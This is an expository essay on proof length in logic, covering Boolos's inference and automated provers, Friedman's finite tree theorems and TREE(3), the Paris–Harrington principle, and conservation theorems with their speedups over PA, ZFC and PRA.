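These do not show how to prove the conclusion. With a limit of 300 seconds, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. Given only a single definition that combines the two, E found a proof in 0.3 seconds.

E's proof with two definitions has 45 inferences. E proved that the set of y with p(1, y) is inductive, and that if the set of y with p(x, y) is inductive, so is the set of y with p(sx, y). It then applied the second lemma four times to get from 1 to 5, which is enough because the first argument of f is only 5. Unlike the human proof, it never shows that every x in N is good.

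The provers search for cut-free proofs, so they do not find the definitions. Introducing p amounts to a cut on a formula that does not occur in the problem, and a search that avoids cuts is unlikely to try it. Benzmüller and colleagues note that cut-free search makes automation more robust but removes some short proofs from the search space. They suggest that a prover could introduce ind and p routinely whenever the premises define a function by recursion, and they thought in 2022 that full automation was within reach.

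Four years later, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, still describe a person supplying one definition before the provers complete the proof. Their account concerns provers that search by fixed rules. Boolos's proof may be in a language model's training data, so testing whether the model can invent such a definition would require a problem whose solution nobody has published.

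### Does the example show that people reason in second-order logic?

Boolos argued that people readily see that the inference is valid but cannot be going through a first-order derivation, even unconsciously, because no brain could hold one. He concluded that no standard first-order system is a satisfactory idealization of how people recognize logical consequences, including first-order consequences.

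Heck takes Boolos to have argued for the stronger claim that a proper formalization of ordinary mathematical reasoning must be second-order. The argument came up in a dispute about a logic without the cut rule. Harvey Friedman had objected that such a logic cannot formalize real mathematics, since some theorems with ten-page proofs have no cut-free proof that would fit in the solar system. Heck replied that if speedup is a good argument for keeping cut, then Boolos's example is an equally good argument for second-order logic.

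Friedman (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, answered that the problem disappears if we treat Boolos's inference as part of wider mathematics rather than as an inference in logic. In ZFC, which is a first-order theory, we can form the set N for any objects and functions that satisfy the five premises. The double induction then gives a short first-order proof from the ZFC axioms that the conclusion holds in all such cases. Much less than ZFC is enough. We can instead add to the five premises a few first-order axioms about a second kind of object, called sets, with one axiom for each set in the proof.

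Heck replied that this does not address Boolos's claim, because the reasoning that convinces us still is not a first-order derivation from the premises. This seems right, but it does not favour second-order logic over first-order set theory. The same short proof works in both, and both assume that the same sets exist. They differ in whether comprehension counts as logic or as mathematics, and we cannot settle that by the length of the proof. The example does rule out the view that people use only the five premises and first-order rules.

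It is also unclear whether people who readily accept the inference see that it is valid. Someone who pictures the positive integers and thinks "f(5, 5) is a number, and every number has D" has recognized that the conclusion is true on one reading of the symbols. For the inference to be valid, the conclusion must be true on every reading that makes the premises true. Seeing this takes the further thought that only the objects reachable from 1 matter, which is an informal statement of the definition of N.

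Another worry is whether second-order proofs can be trusted. Arnon Avron pointed out in *Explosion and Cut Required* that the cut rule only speeds up proofs of theorems that can be proved without it, while second-order logic also proves new and sometimes less certain theorems. He valued reliability more than speed. For Boolos's inference the risk is small. Given any objects that satisfy the five premises, we can let the set variables range over all sets of those objects. Comprehension is then true, so any first-order conclusion of the second-order proof is true as well. Pure second-order logic therefore proves no new first-order consequences of first-order premises. New arithmetical theorems appear only when a theory such as PA also extends its induction axioms to formulas about sets.

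Ketland's 2005 article uses simpler inferences to argue against nominalism, the view that numbers, sets and functions do not exist. For example, if 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. One can express this in first-order logic without mentioning numbers, by using 100 variables and stating that they stand for different people. The conclusion is obvious to anyone who can count, but Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation probably has more than 10^8 symbols. The short proof uses numbers and functions, so Ketland concludes that nominalists have no acceptable reason to believe the inference is valid.

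This case is weaker than Boolos's, because Boolos proved his lower bound and Ketland's figure is an estimate. Even if the derivation does need 10^8 symbols, it would take up only about 100 megabytes, and a computer could write and check it. A nominalist who trusts the computer could then accept the inference without any mathematics about sets. This answer doesn't work for Boolos's inference, because no computer could store f(4, 4) symbols.

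## Theorems about finite trees whose arithmetic proofs are too long to write

PA has the induction axioms that Boolos's premises lack, so it can easily prove that f(5, 5) exists. In the early 1980s Harvey Friedman found theorems about finite trees that involve much larger numbers. PA proves these theorems too, but its proofs are too long for anyone to write down.

### Kruskal's tree theorem

A tree here is a finite set of points, called vertices, that branch out from a single vertex, the root. Tree S embeds in tree T if we can match each vertex of S with a different vertex of T in a way that preserves closest common ancestors. This means that if z is the closest common ancestor of x and y in S, then the match of z is the closest common ancestor of the matches of x and y in T. A vertex counts as its own ancestor.

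The two trees with three vertices are the chain, a root with a child and a grandchild, and the fork, a root with two children. The chain does not embed in the fork, because no path down the fork has three vertices. The fork does not embed in the chain, because the closest common ancestor of its two children is a third vertex, while the closest common ancestor of any two vertices in a chain is one of those two. Both trees embed in the four-vertex tree whose root has one child, which has two children.

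Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. The language of PA cannot even express this, because PA does not speak of infinite sequences. Friedman's finite form avoids them by limiting the sizes of the trees:

For every k there is an n such that, in any sequence of n trees whose ith tree has at most k + i vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

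Let L(k) be the length of the longest sequence that satisfies the size limit and in which no tree embeds in a later one. The least n in the theorem is L(k) + 1. For k = 2, we can start with the fork. All later trees must be chains, because every other tree contains a fork. The second tree can be a chain of four vertices, followed by chains of three, two and one, for a total of five trees. Starting with a chain of three also gives at most five, so L(2) = 5.

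*Integer Thresholds in FFF* (Friedman 2006) gives the values 1, 2 and 5 for k = 0, 1 and 2, and an estimate of well under 100 for k = 3. For k = 4, the number is far too large for a computer.

### TREE(3)

The function TREE uses trees whose vertices are labelled with colours. TREE(k) is the length of the longest sequence of these trees, using k colours in total, in which the ith tree has at most i vertices and no tree embeds in a later one with all colours matching.

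The first tree has one vertex. With one colour, it embeds in every other tree, so TREE(1) = 1. With two colours, if the first tree is a red vertex, all later trees must be entirely blue. The second tree can have two blue vertices, and the third can only be a single blue vertex, which embeds in every blue tree. So TREE(2) = 3, and Googology Wiki's *TREE sequence* gives the same three trees. Friedman's posts give TREE(2) = 2, but this sequence shows that value is a mistake.

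TREE(3) is finite, but it is much larger than any number in the previous sections except the busy beaver numbers. Friedman (2006), in *Sigma01/optimal/size*, calls Graham's number, a famously large number from a problem about colourings, "PUNY" in comparison. He also gives a lower bound using the theory ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, a part of second-order arithmetic with a strong principle of induction along infinite orderings. If this theory proves that a given Turing machine halts on a blank tape, and the number of symbols in the proof is at most an exponential tower of 1,000 2s, then the machine halts in fewer than TREE(3) steps.

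### One general theorem and its instances

PA proves each instance of Friedman's finite form, but not the statement for all k at once. For k = 10, a program can go through all sequences of n trees that obey the size limit, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it reaches an n for which every sequence contains an embedding. PA can verify this calculation step by step. Each instance is a Σ1 sentence, meaning it has the form "there is an n that passes a certain mechanical test". Even Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence by checking a suitable n.

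In second-order arithmetic, a short argument proves the statement for every k. Suppose that for some k there were arbitrarily long sequences without an embedding. Only finitely many trees can come first, so arbitrarily long ones start with the same tree. Among these, arbitrarily long ones also share the same second tree, and so on. This gives an infinite sequence without an embedding, contradicting Kruskal's theorem, whose proof is also short. The instance for k = 10 follows in one more step.

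The bounded Gödel sentences G_n had a similar pair of proofs, but the short proof here requires more trust. We knew that the exhaustive search for a proof of G_n would succeed if T is consistent, but we know only from Kruskal's theorem that the search through sequences of trees will end. The consistency of second-order arithmetic is not enough to guarantee this, because a consistent theory, such as PA plus the negation of Con(PA), can prove a false Σ1 sentence. A reader who accepts the short proof must therefore believe that second-order arithmetic proves no false Σ1 sentences. Running the search cannot settle doubts, since it would never finish in practice.

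### Which theory each bound concerns

The best-known example is the instance for k = 10, where the ith tree has at most i + 10 vertices. According to the usual account, every PA-proof of it has at least as many symbols as a tower of 1,000 2s. This figure goes back to Craig Smoryński's article *The varieties of arboreal experience* (1982), which presented Friedman's work. Friedman did not publish a specific bound. In his post *Predicatively Unfeasible Integers* (1998), he recalled claiming that the least n was gigantic for k as small as 11. There he measured such numbers against ATR₀, a theory stronger than PA that logicians often use to mark the limit of predicative mathematics. Predicative mathematics avoids definitions, such as Boolos's definition of N, that define a set in terms of a collection that includes it. ATR₀ cannot prove Kruskal's theorem.

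In 1985, Rick Smith published a different theorem with a tower of the same height, based on one of Friedman's arguments. The theorem is about TREE(6), and *Clarification of Smith Article* (Friedman 2006) states it for proofs in ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, which is much stronger than PA. Two days later, *Sigma01/optimal* (Friedman 2006) sketched a proof that three colours are enough for the same bound.

Friedman's later bounds for trees without labels are much larger. He claims that every PA-proof that L(4) exists has at least A(10) symbols, where A(n) is an Ackermann function, roughly f(n, n) for the function f in Boolos's inference. Even f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s. He also claims that ACA, the part of second-order arithmetic in which only formulas without set quantifiers define sets, proves it in at most 10,000 symbols. For L(5), he gives the bound A(10) even for proofs in ATR, a version of ATR₀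 with full induction. (The post prints the number for k = 4 here, but this must be a slip, because ATR includes ACA and therefore has the 10,000-symbol proof.)

| Vertices in the ith tree | Labels | Theory | Symbols in a proof, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i + 10 | none | PA | tower of 1,000 2s | *The varieties of arboreal experience* |
| i + 4 | none | PA | A(10) | Friedman |
| i + 5 | none | ATR | A(10) | Friedman |
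| i | six | ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI | tower of 1,000 2s | Friedman, after Smith |
| i | three | ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI | tower of 1,000 2s | Friedman |

The bound for L(4) also improves the one for k = 10. Friedman states that L(4) exceeds the least witness (the smallest number that passes the test) of every Σ1 sentence that PA proves in at most A(10) symbols. L(10) is at least as large as L(4), because a larger k only loosens the size limit. So every PA proof that L(10) exists also has more than A(10) symbols. The post does not prove these claims, though Friedman did sketch proofs of the bounds for TREE(6) and TREE(3).

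### Why a huge witness requires a long proof

These lower bounds hold because a short proof that a number exists limits how large the number can be. A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that some program for the function halts on every input. Every theory has provably total functions that grow very fast, but some computable functions grow faster than all of them.

Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, gives a general version of the argument. Take a family of true Σ1 sentences, such as "TREE(k) exists" for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let W(k) be the least witness of the kth sentence. To bound the lengths of PA-proofs, choose a stronger theory U that proves every Σ1 theorem of PA to be true. Then:

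1. U proves that for all p and k there is a number y such that, if p is the code of a PA-proof of the kth sentence, y is a witness for it.
2. A program can find such a y by searching, and U proves that the search always ends. Let g(p, k) be the result. We can assume that g never decreases when p or k grows.
3. W(k) is therefore at most g(p, k) whenever p codes a PA-proof of the kth sentence.
4. Suppose that p is at most f(k), where f is provably total in U. Then W(k) is at most g(f(k), k), which is also a provably total function of k in U. If W eventually outgrows all such functions, this is impossible for large k.

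So the code of the shortest PA-proof must eventually exceed f(k) for every such f. The code is at most exponential in the number of symbols, so the number of symbols must also eventually exceed every such f(k). TREE eventually outgrows every function provably total in ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, so we can use this theory as U.

The argument does not determine how large k has to be. To get a bound for a particular number such as TREE(6), Friedman uses infinite ordinals, which continue counting beyond the finite numbers: ω comes after all of them, followed by ω + 1, and so on. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends, but it can be extremely long. The argument has four steps:

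1. Suppose that ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI has a short proof that TREE(6) exists. From a proof of a Σ1 sentence in this theory, one can extract a descending sequence of p ordinals, where p is at least as large as some witness. The proof also limits how complicated the notation for each ordinal can be.
2. Draw each notation as a tree with two labels, chosen so that a tree can embed in a later one only if its ordinal is no larger. Since the ordinals descend, no tree in the sequence embeds in a later one.
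3. These trees are too big for the start of the sequence, where the ith tree may have only i vertices. So put a long list of other trees in front, using the remaining four labels to prevent embeddings. Friedman's list has a tower of 1,008 2s entries, which leaves enough room for the trees that follow.
4. The combined sequence has more than p trees and no embedding. But the witness from step 1 is at most p, so every sequence of p trees must contain an embedding. This is a contradiction, so the proof cannot be that short.

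With three labels, Friedman's list starts with a single vertex labelled 3, and label 3 never appears again. Thirteen small trees with label 2 follow, and then more than A(A(7000)) trees in which exactly one vertex has label 2. After that, every vertex has label 1, so the trees are in effect unlabelled, but the first of them can have more than A(A(7000)) vertices.

### The Paris–Harrington theorem

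In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published a statement about colourings that is true but unprovable in PA. Call a non-empty set of natural numbers large if it has at least as many elements as its smallest member. {3, 7, 12} is large, for example, but {5, 9, 20} is not. The principle is:

For all k, m and n there is an N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {0, ..., N − 1} with k colours, there is a large set of at least m numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour.

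PA does not prove this for all k, m and n, but it proves each instance by a finite search. Freund studied how long these proofs are in IΣ_j, the part of PA with induction only for formulas with at most j alternating groups of quantifiers, starting with "there is". For fixed n and k, IΣ_(n−1) has a short and natural proof that N exists for every m.

With one less level of induction, the proofs become enormous. Suppose we use e(n) colours and require n + 1 numbers, where e(n) is a certain function bounded by an exponential tower of fixed height. Freund shows that, for all sufficiently large n, every proof in IΣ_(n−2) that N exists then has a code of at least F_ε₀(n − 3). With two fewer levels, eight colours are enough for a similar bound. Freund left open whether a fixed number of colours also works for IΣ_(n−2).

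F_ε₀ belongs to a hierarchy of functions indexed by ordinals. F₀(n) is n + 1, and each further function applies the previous one n + 1 times, starting from n. F₁(n) is therefore 2n + 1, and F₂ grows exponentially. At ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, the value at n comes from an earlier function, whose index increases with n. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. F_ε₀ eventually outgrows every function provably total in PA.

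In this problem the theory changes with n, whereas the method above compares proofs in one fixed theory. Freund therefore defines a modified kind of PA-proof in which using complex induction axioms greatly increases a proof's official size. The method applies to these "slow" proofs, and the bound for ordinary proofs in IΣ_(n−2) follows.

Freund compares this result with Smith's. One could in principle confirm Smith's bound by checking every proof with fewer symbols than a tower of 1,000 2s. Freund's bound holds only for sufficiently large n, and the n at which it starts to hold could be too large for the bound to have practical significance. But Freund's bound does not depend on how one formalizes proofs, while an exact figure such as Smith's might.

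Freund also argues that if a family of proofs follows one intelligible idea, elementary means should be enough to show that the idea always works. Such proofs could not grow as fast as these do. Freund concludes that the proofs in IΣ_(n−2) do not follow a single natural idea, although those in IΣ_(n−1) appear to.

### Huge numbers with short proofs in PA

Full PA has every level of induction, so it also contains the short proofs of the Paris–Harrington instances. A number's size alone does not make its existence proof long. Another example is Friedman's number n(3), the length of the longest sequence of the digits 1, 2 and 3 in which no block from position i to 2i is a subsequence of a later block from position j to 2j. With two digits, the longest length is 11. Friedman proved that n(3) is larger than f(7198, 158386), where f is again the function in Boolos's inference, but proving that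 n(3) exists takes only a low level of PA's induction.

*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses short proofs of this kind to obtain an unexpected result about consistency. Slow consistency, introduced by Sy-David Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, states that, for every x, if F_ε₀(x) exists, then IΣ_x is consistent. Since F_ε₀(x) exists for every x, slow consistency is true exactly when PA is consistent. But PA does not prove that F_ε₀(x) exists for every x. PA does not prove slow consistency either, and even PA plus slow consistency does not prove Con(PA).

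Let PA* here be PA plus slow consistency. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA proves Con_PA*(n), which states that no PA*-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, with a proof whose size is at most a fixed power of n. The argument has two parts:

1. IΣ₁ proves that, for every x, if F_ε₀(x) exists, then Con_PA*(x) holds. One proof covers all x.
2. For each n, PA proves that F_ε₀(n) exists, in at most a fixed power of n symbols.

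The second part resembles the lemmas Aᵢ used to reach a tower of 2s, which turned a jump of x into a jump of 2^x. Gentzen's proofs of induction along ordinals use powers of ω in a similar way, and Freund and Pakhomov adapt his construction so that the formulas stay short. Each step up requires induction for a more complex formula, and PA has as many levels of induction as any particular n requires.

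Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-size proofs of the bounded consistency statements of PA + Con(PA). The result for slow consistency does not contradict this, because the first part of the argument for that result fails if Con(PA) replaces slow consistency.

The tree functions outgrow F_ε₀ as well. If Friedman's bound for L(4) is correct, then L(4) is larger than F_ε₀(10^100), because PA can prove in far fewer than A(10) symbols that F_ε₀(10^100) exists.

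### Are these theorems natural?

The tree theorems show that very long proofs in PA can also arise from combinatorics. They are only about trees and numbers, whereas the sentences G_n are about their own proofs, so a critic could dismiss the length of those proofs as a trick of self-reference. Kruskal proved the infinite theorem to settle a conjecture of Andrew Vázsonyi, and the short proofs of its finite instances use that theorem in an ordinary way.

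But combinatorialists had not been asking about the finite versions. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the set be large, without which PA can prove the theorem. Friedman chose the size limits on the trees, and in 1998 he said he was "looking for a comparably compelling example of a large integer" that predicative mathematics cannot capture. He conceded that none of his new examples had quite the "high school" flavour of n(3). Thirteen years after Smith's paper, Pudlak wrote that lower bounds in strong theories exist only for artificial statements, so he presumably considered the tree theorems artificial.

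I think the objection about naturalness matters less than a limit on the method. The method derives its bounds from the size of the least witness, so they apply only to sentences that assert the existence of a huge number. The four colour theorem and the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) are Π1 sentences. They claim that every map or number passes a test, so they have no witness whose size could force a long proof.

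## Conservation theorems: when a stronger theory shortens proofs and when it does not

Second-order logic reduces the proof of Boolos's inference to a page, although it proves no new first-order consequences of first-order premises. Many other extensions shorten proofs without adding theorems of a given kind. A theory S that extends T is conservative over T for a class of sentences if T already proves every sentence of that class that S proves. T's proofs of these sentences may be much longer than S's.

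Conservativity implies that some computable function bounds the length of the shortest T-proof in terms of the length of the S-proof, provided a program can recognise the sentences of the class. As in the argument for Royer's condition, the program can search for a T-proof of each sentence in the class that has an S-proof of at most a given length. Every search ends, because T proves all these sentences.

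This is consistent with the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, by which any proper extension of a theory like PA has noncomputable speedup over it. The speedup in that theorem comes from sentences of the form "A or B", where A is the new axiom. If S is conservative for a class of sentences, these usually lie outside that class.

Computable speedups can still differ greatly in size. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, observe that the best-known conservation results in arithmetic typically follow one of two patterns. Either the speedup is as large as the tower function, or every S-proof of a sentence in the class translates into a T-proof that is at most polynomially longer. Nobody has proved that conservation results must follow one of these patterns.

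### Sets and classes that add no theorems

Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZFC with classes, which are collections of sets, such as the collection of all sets. A formula defines a class if it quantifies only over sets. ACA₀ similarly extends PA with sets of numbers, and a formula defines a set if it quantifies only over numbers. Induction in ACA₀ is the single axiom that a set contains every number if it contains 0 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x.

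ACA₀ is conservative over PA for sentences about numbers. Suppose PA does not prove such a sentence φ. By Gödel's completeness theorem, there is a structure in which the axioms of PA are true and φ is false. We keep the numbers of this structure and take as its sets the collections of numbers that formulas of PA define in it. All the axioms of ACA₀ are then true, and φ is still false because it is only about numbers. So ACA₀ does not prove φ. The same argument with definable classes shows that GB is conservative over ZFC for sentences about sets.

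The argument compares structures and does not translate proofs, so it gives no information about proof length. Pudlak showed in 1986 that both extensions have tower speedup. Let t(n) be a tower of n 2s. The sentence Con_ZFC(t(n)) has a GB-proof of size O(n²), but every ZFC-proof of it has at least t(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. A theorem with a GB-proof of size m can therefore require a ZFC-proof as long as a tower of 2s with height proportional to √m. Solovay proved in 1990 that the growth is never worse than this, up to the constant of proportionality.

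### Truth on an initial segment

The short proofs use a definition of truth that ACA₀ can justify only for some numbers. Let J(x) be the formula "there is a set that correctly records which arithmetical sentences of depth at most x are true". ACA₀ proves three facts:

1. J(0). The sentences of depth 0 are equations such as 2 + 3 = 5, and a formula without set quantifiers can define which of them are true.
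2. J(x) → J(x + 1). From the set for depth x, we can define the set for depth x + 1. "A and B" is true if both A and B are in the first set, and "for all y, A(y)" is true if it contains A(n) for every n.
3. J(x) → Con_PA(x). A PA-proof of at most x symbols contains only formulas of depth at most x. The induction axioms in it are true, because the numbers that satisfy such a formula form a set, and ACA₀ has induction for sets. Each step preserves truth, so the proof does not end in 0 = 1.

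J(x) quantifies over sets, so ACA₀ has no induction axiom for it and cannot conclude that J(x) holds for every x. If it could, ACA₀ would prove Con(PA) and would not be conservative over PA. ACA₀ cannot rule out that J holds only on a proper initial segment of the numbers that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1.

The lemmas Aᵢ, used earlier to reach a tower of 2s, work for any property that holds for 0 and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. Applied to J, they give an ACA₀-proof of J(t(n)) whose size is at most a fixed power of n. Con_PA(t(n)) then follows from fact 3. Solovay found the corresponding segment for GB and ZFC.

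ACA, the theory in which Friedman measured the length of a proof that L(4) exists, has the same set existence axioms as ACA₀ but also has induction for formulas with set quantifiers. It therefore proves J(x) for every x, and hence Con(PA). This makes its speedup over PA noncomputable. If Friedman's bounds for L(4) are right, ACA₀ has no proof of practical length that L(4) exists, because by the tower bound such a proof could be converted into a PA-proof shorter than his lower bound.

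### Translating proofs

One usually shows that a speedup is at most polynomial by describing a program that turns S-proofs into T-proofs. The simplest method is an interpretation, which translates formulas of S into formulas of T so that the axioms of S become theorems of T.

RCA₀, the usual starting point of reverse mathematics, which studies which axioms theorems require, is an example. It has only those sets of numbers whose membership a program can decide, and induction only for Σ₁ formulas. We can interpret it in IΣ₁, the part of PA with the same induction, by replacing each set with a program that decides it. Each line of an RCA₀-proof then becomes a line about programs, with a short derivation connecting it to earlier lines.

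This method fails for WKL₀, which adds to RCA₀ weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. Many theorems of analysis and logic, including the completeness theorem, are equivalent to this lemma over RCA₀. A program may decide which strings belong to a tree even though no program computes an infinite path through it, so we cannot replace the path by a program.

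Forcing avoids having to define the path. It uses conditions, each giving partial information about the new object. For a path, a condition can be an infinite subtree that the path must stay inside, and a smaller subtree is a stronger condition. For every formula φ of S, one follows the structure of φ to write a formula of T expressing that a condition s forces φ. For example, s forces "not φ" if neither s nor any stronger condition forces φ.

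To translate an S-proof, we replace each line φ with "every condition forces φ". We then need T-proofs of the following:

- Every condition forces the axioms of S.
- If every condition forces the premises of a logical rule, every condition forces its conclusion.
- If every condition forces the final theorem, the theorem is true.

The last of these usually holds only for a certain class of sentences, and S is conservative over T for that class. If a program can write all these T-proofs in polynomial time, it can also translate the whole S-proof in polynomial time. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues credit this technique to Jeremy Avigad. Petr Hájek and Avigad showed that WKL₀ has at most polynomial speedup over RCA₀ for a class that includes all sentences about numbers.

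### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that however we colour the pairs of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. RCA₀ does not prove this theorem. But Patey and Yokoyama showed that adding it to RCA₀ gives no new theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a certain mechanical test". The Goldbach and twin prime conjectures can both be written in this form.

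A tower speedup would have made this result much less relevant in practice, since a short proof using Ramsey's theorem might correspond only to RCA₀-proofs too long to write down. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues ruled out such a speedup by giving a polynomial-time translation into RCA₀-proofs, which also works for proofs that use weak König's lemma.

Their conditions are finite sets that are large in a sense similar to that in the Paris–Harrington theorem. A set is ω-large if its number of elements exceeds its smallest member. It is ω^n-large if removing its smallest member k leaves a set containing k successive ω^(n−1)-large blocks. For example, {2, ..., 14} is ω²-large because removing 2 leaves the ω-large blocks {3, ..., 6} and {7, ..., 14}. An interval starting at 2 has to extend to about 22.5 trillion to be ω³-large.

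The proof relies on the explicit bound that, however we colour the pairs of an ω^(300x)-large set, it has an ω^x-large subset whose pairs all have the same colour. We fix a proper initial segment of the numbers that is closed under addition, and define a condition as a finite set that is ω^x-large for some x beyond this segment. If x is beyond the segment, then so is x/300, because otherwise the sum of 300 copies of x/300, which is x, would be in the segment. So every condition has a subset that is also a condition and whose pairs all have the same colour, which makes it possible to force Ramsey's theorem.

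Patey and Yokoyama's argument gave no usable bound in place of 300x. An exponential bound would not have worked, because in general we can shrink a definable segment to one closed under multiplication, but not to one closed under x → 2^x.

We can find such a segment in RCA₀ by considering two cases. If induction fails for some formula one level more complex than Σ1, the failure defines a segment that does not contain every number. If induction holds for all these formulas, we can construct a larger number system in which the original numbers form the segment. The translation produces a proof for each case and combines them.

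### The same theorem over a weaker base

RCA₀* has induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, plus an axiom that 2^x always exists. Adding Ramsey's theorem for pairs to RCA₀* is conservative for the same class of sentences, but here Kołodziejczyk and colleagues found a tower speedup, even for sentences stating that a number with some checkable property exists.

The speedup arises because RCA₀* does not prove that, for every k, every infinite set has a subset of k elements. Here a set is infinite if it has no largest member. With Ramsey's theorem added, RCA₀* proves that if every infinite set has a subset of k elements, then every infinite set has a subset of 2^k elements.

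The main step is to show that if every infinite set has a subset of k elements, then every infinite set has a subset of 2^(k/2) elements. We can colour the pairs of 2^(k/2) points so that no k points have all their pairs in one colour. Suppose an infinite set A had no subset of 2^(k/2) elements. The members of A divide the number line into intervals, which we match in order to the points. We colour a pair of numbers from different intervals like the corresponding pair of points, and all other pairs red. Ramsey's theorem then gives an infinite one-coloured set, and we keep at most one of its numbers from each interval. The resulting set is still infinite but has no subset of k elements, which contradicts the assumption.

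This applies to the set of all towers t(0), t(1), t(2) and so on. The set is infinite because 2^x always exists, and if it has more than k elements, t(k) exists. The property "every infinite set has a subset with t(k) elements" passes from k to k + 1, so the lemmas Aᵢ apply again. RCA₀* with Ramsey's theorem proves that t(t(t(n))) exists, and the length of the proof is at most polynomial in n.

Without Ramsey's theorem, cut elimination bounds the numbers that a short proof can show to exist. If an RCA₀*-proof of m symbols shows that some number has a certain simple property, then a number no larger than t(t(p(m))) has it, where p is a fixed polynomial. So p(m) must be at least t(n). In RCA₀, Σ1 induction gives one short proof that t(x) exists for every x, so these sentences do not show a speedup when Ramsey's theorem is added to RCA₀.

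### Truth predicates over PA

Instead of sets that record truth up to a certain depth, we can add to PA a single predicate "x is true" for all arithmetical sentences. Its axioms follow the structure of sentences. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. How much the predicate shortens proofs depends on the induction axioms that come with it:

| Induction for truth | New arithmetical theorems | Speedup over PA |
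|---|---|---|
| None (the theory CT⁻) | None | At most polynomial |
| For the truth of A(0), A(1), A(2), ..., for every arithmetical formula A | None | Tower |
| For every formula that mentions truth | Con(PA), among others | Noncomputable |

In *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019) proved the polynomial bound by constructing a polynomial-time translation of CT⁻-proofs into PA-proofs. They obtained the same result for two other theories, in which the truth predicate can also apply to sentences about truth. Graham Leigh had earlier proved conservativity, also by translating proofs, but his method bounded the growth in proof length only by a tower of exponentials.

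Enayat and colleagues credit the tower speedup to Fischer. The additional axiom in the second row implies in one step that all of PA's infinitely many induction axioms are true. The numbers x for which every PA-proof of at most x lines has a true conclusion then form an initial segment closed under adding 1, and the argument continues as for ACA₀. CT⁻ alone does not prove the additional axiom, since otherwise adding it could not shorten proofs this much.

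When the base theory has finitely many axioms, one can verify separately that each axiom is true. Fischer showed that CT⁻ has tower speedup over every such base theory of the kind considered here. Adding induction for all formulas that mention truth makes the extension prove Con(PA) in the same way as second-order arithmetic does, so it is no longer conservative.

### Two sets of axioms for the real numbers

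A large speedup is possible even between theories with the same theorems, as the two versions of Presburger arithmetic show. Pakhomov and Daoud prove a similar result for the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Both axiom systems include the usual rules for calculating with numbers and comparing them. One adds, for each formula, an axiom that the numbers satisfying it have a least upper bound if there are any such numbers and they are bounded above. The other adds an axiom that every non-negative number has a square root and, for each odd degree, an axiom that every polynomial of that degree has a root.

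The sentence Root_n states, roughly, that 2 has a y-th root for every whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n). The theory cannot define the whole numbers in general, but a short formula can define x^y for exponents in this range, because x^(ab+c) = (x^a)^b · x^c reduces a large exponent to much smaller ones.

With least upper bounds, the same argument works for every n. Let c be the least upper bound of the numbers above 1 whose y-th power is at most 2. If c^y were less than 2, a slightly larger number would also have a y-th power below 2. If c^y were greater than 2, a slightly smaller number would be an upper bound. So c^y = 2. Only the formula for x^y changes with n, and the proof's length grows like a fixed power of n.

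Any proof of Root_n from the root axioms has to include an axiom of enormous degree. For a prime p, we can build a number system by starting with the rational numbers and repeatedly adding the real square roots of positive numbers and the real roots of polynomials of odd degree below p. Each number added solves an equation of degree less than p, and because p is prime, such steps never produce a p-th root of 2. All the axioms for degrees below p are true in this system, but Root_n is false if p is at most 2^(2^n).

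There is always a prime p between 2^(2^n − 1) and 2^(2^n). A proof of Root_n must therefore contain an axiom with more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols, because the axiom writes x^p as a product of p factors. For n = 6, this is more than 9 × 10^18 symbols.

These examples fit neither of the two patterns. The gap is at least double exponential, but for Presburger arithmetic it is limited by the triple exponential bound on proof length. Pakhomov and Daoud conjecture that an exponential tower of fixed height bounds the length of proofs in the theory of the real numbers.

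### Hilbert's programme and removable tools

In the 1920s Hilbert wanted to justify the use of infinite sets without assuming that they exist. He proposed to formalize all mathematics and prove the formal system consistent by finite, concrete reasoning about strings of symbols. Infinite sets would then be a tool that mathematicians could in principle do without. Zach (2007), in *Hilbert's program then and now*, quotes Hilbert's aim to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics as such once and for all". But as Zach notes, Gödel's theorems rule out the programme in its original form. If a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, the finite reasoning it includes cannot prove it either.

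Conservation theorems preserve part of Hilbert's programme, an idea Simpson (1988) took up in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*. Logicians often identify Hilbert's finite reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which calculates with primitive recursive functions. WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y that passes a certain mechanical test". Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can therefore use WKL₀ as a tool for proving such sentences, knowing that each one it proves also has a proof without infinite sets.

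Caldon and Ignjatović show in *On mathematical instrumentalism* that IΣ₁ has tower speedup over PRA, even though it is conservative over PRA. Zach, in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, traces the results to Ignjatović's 1990 doctoral thesis.

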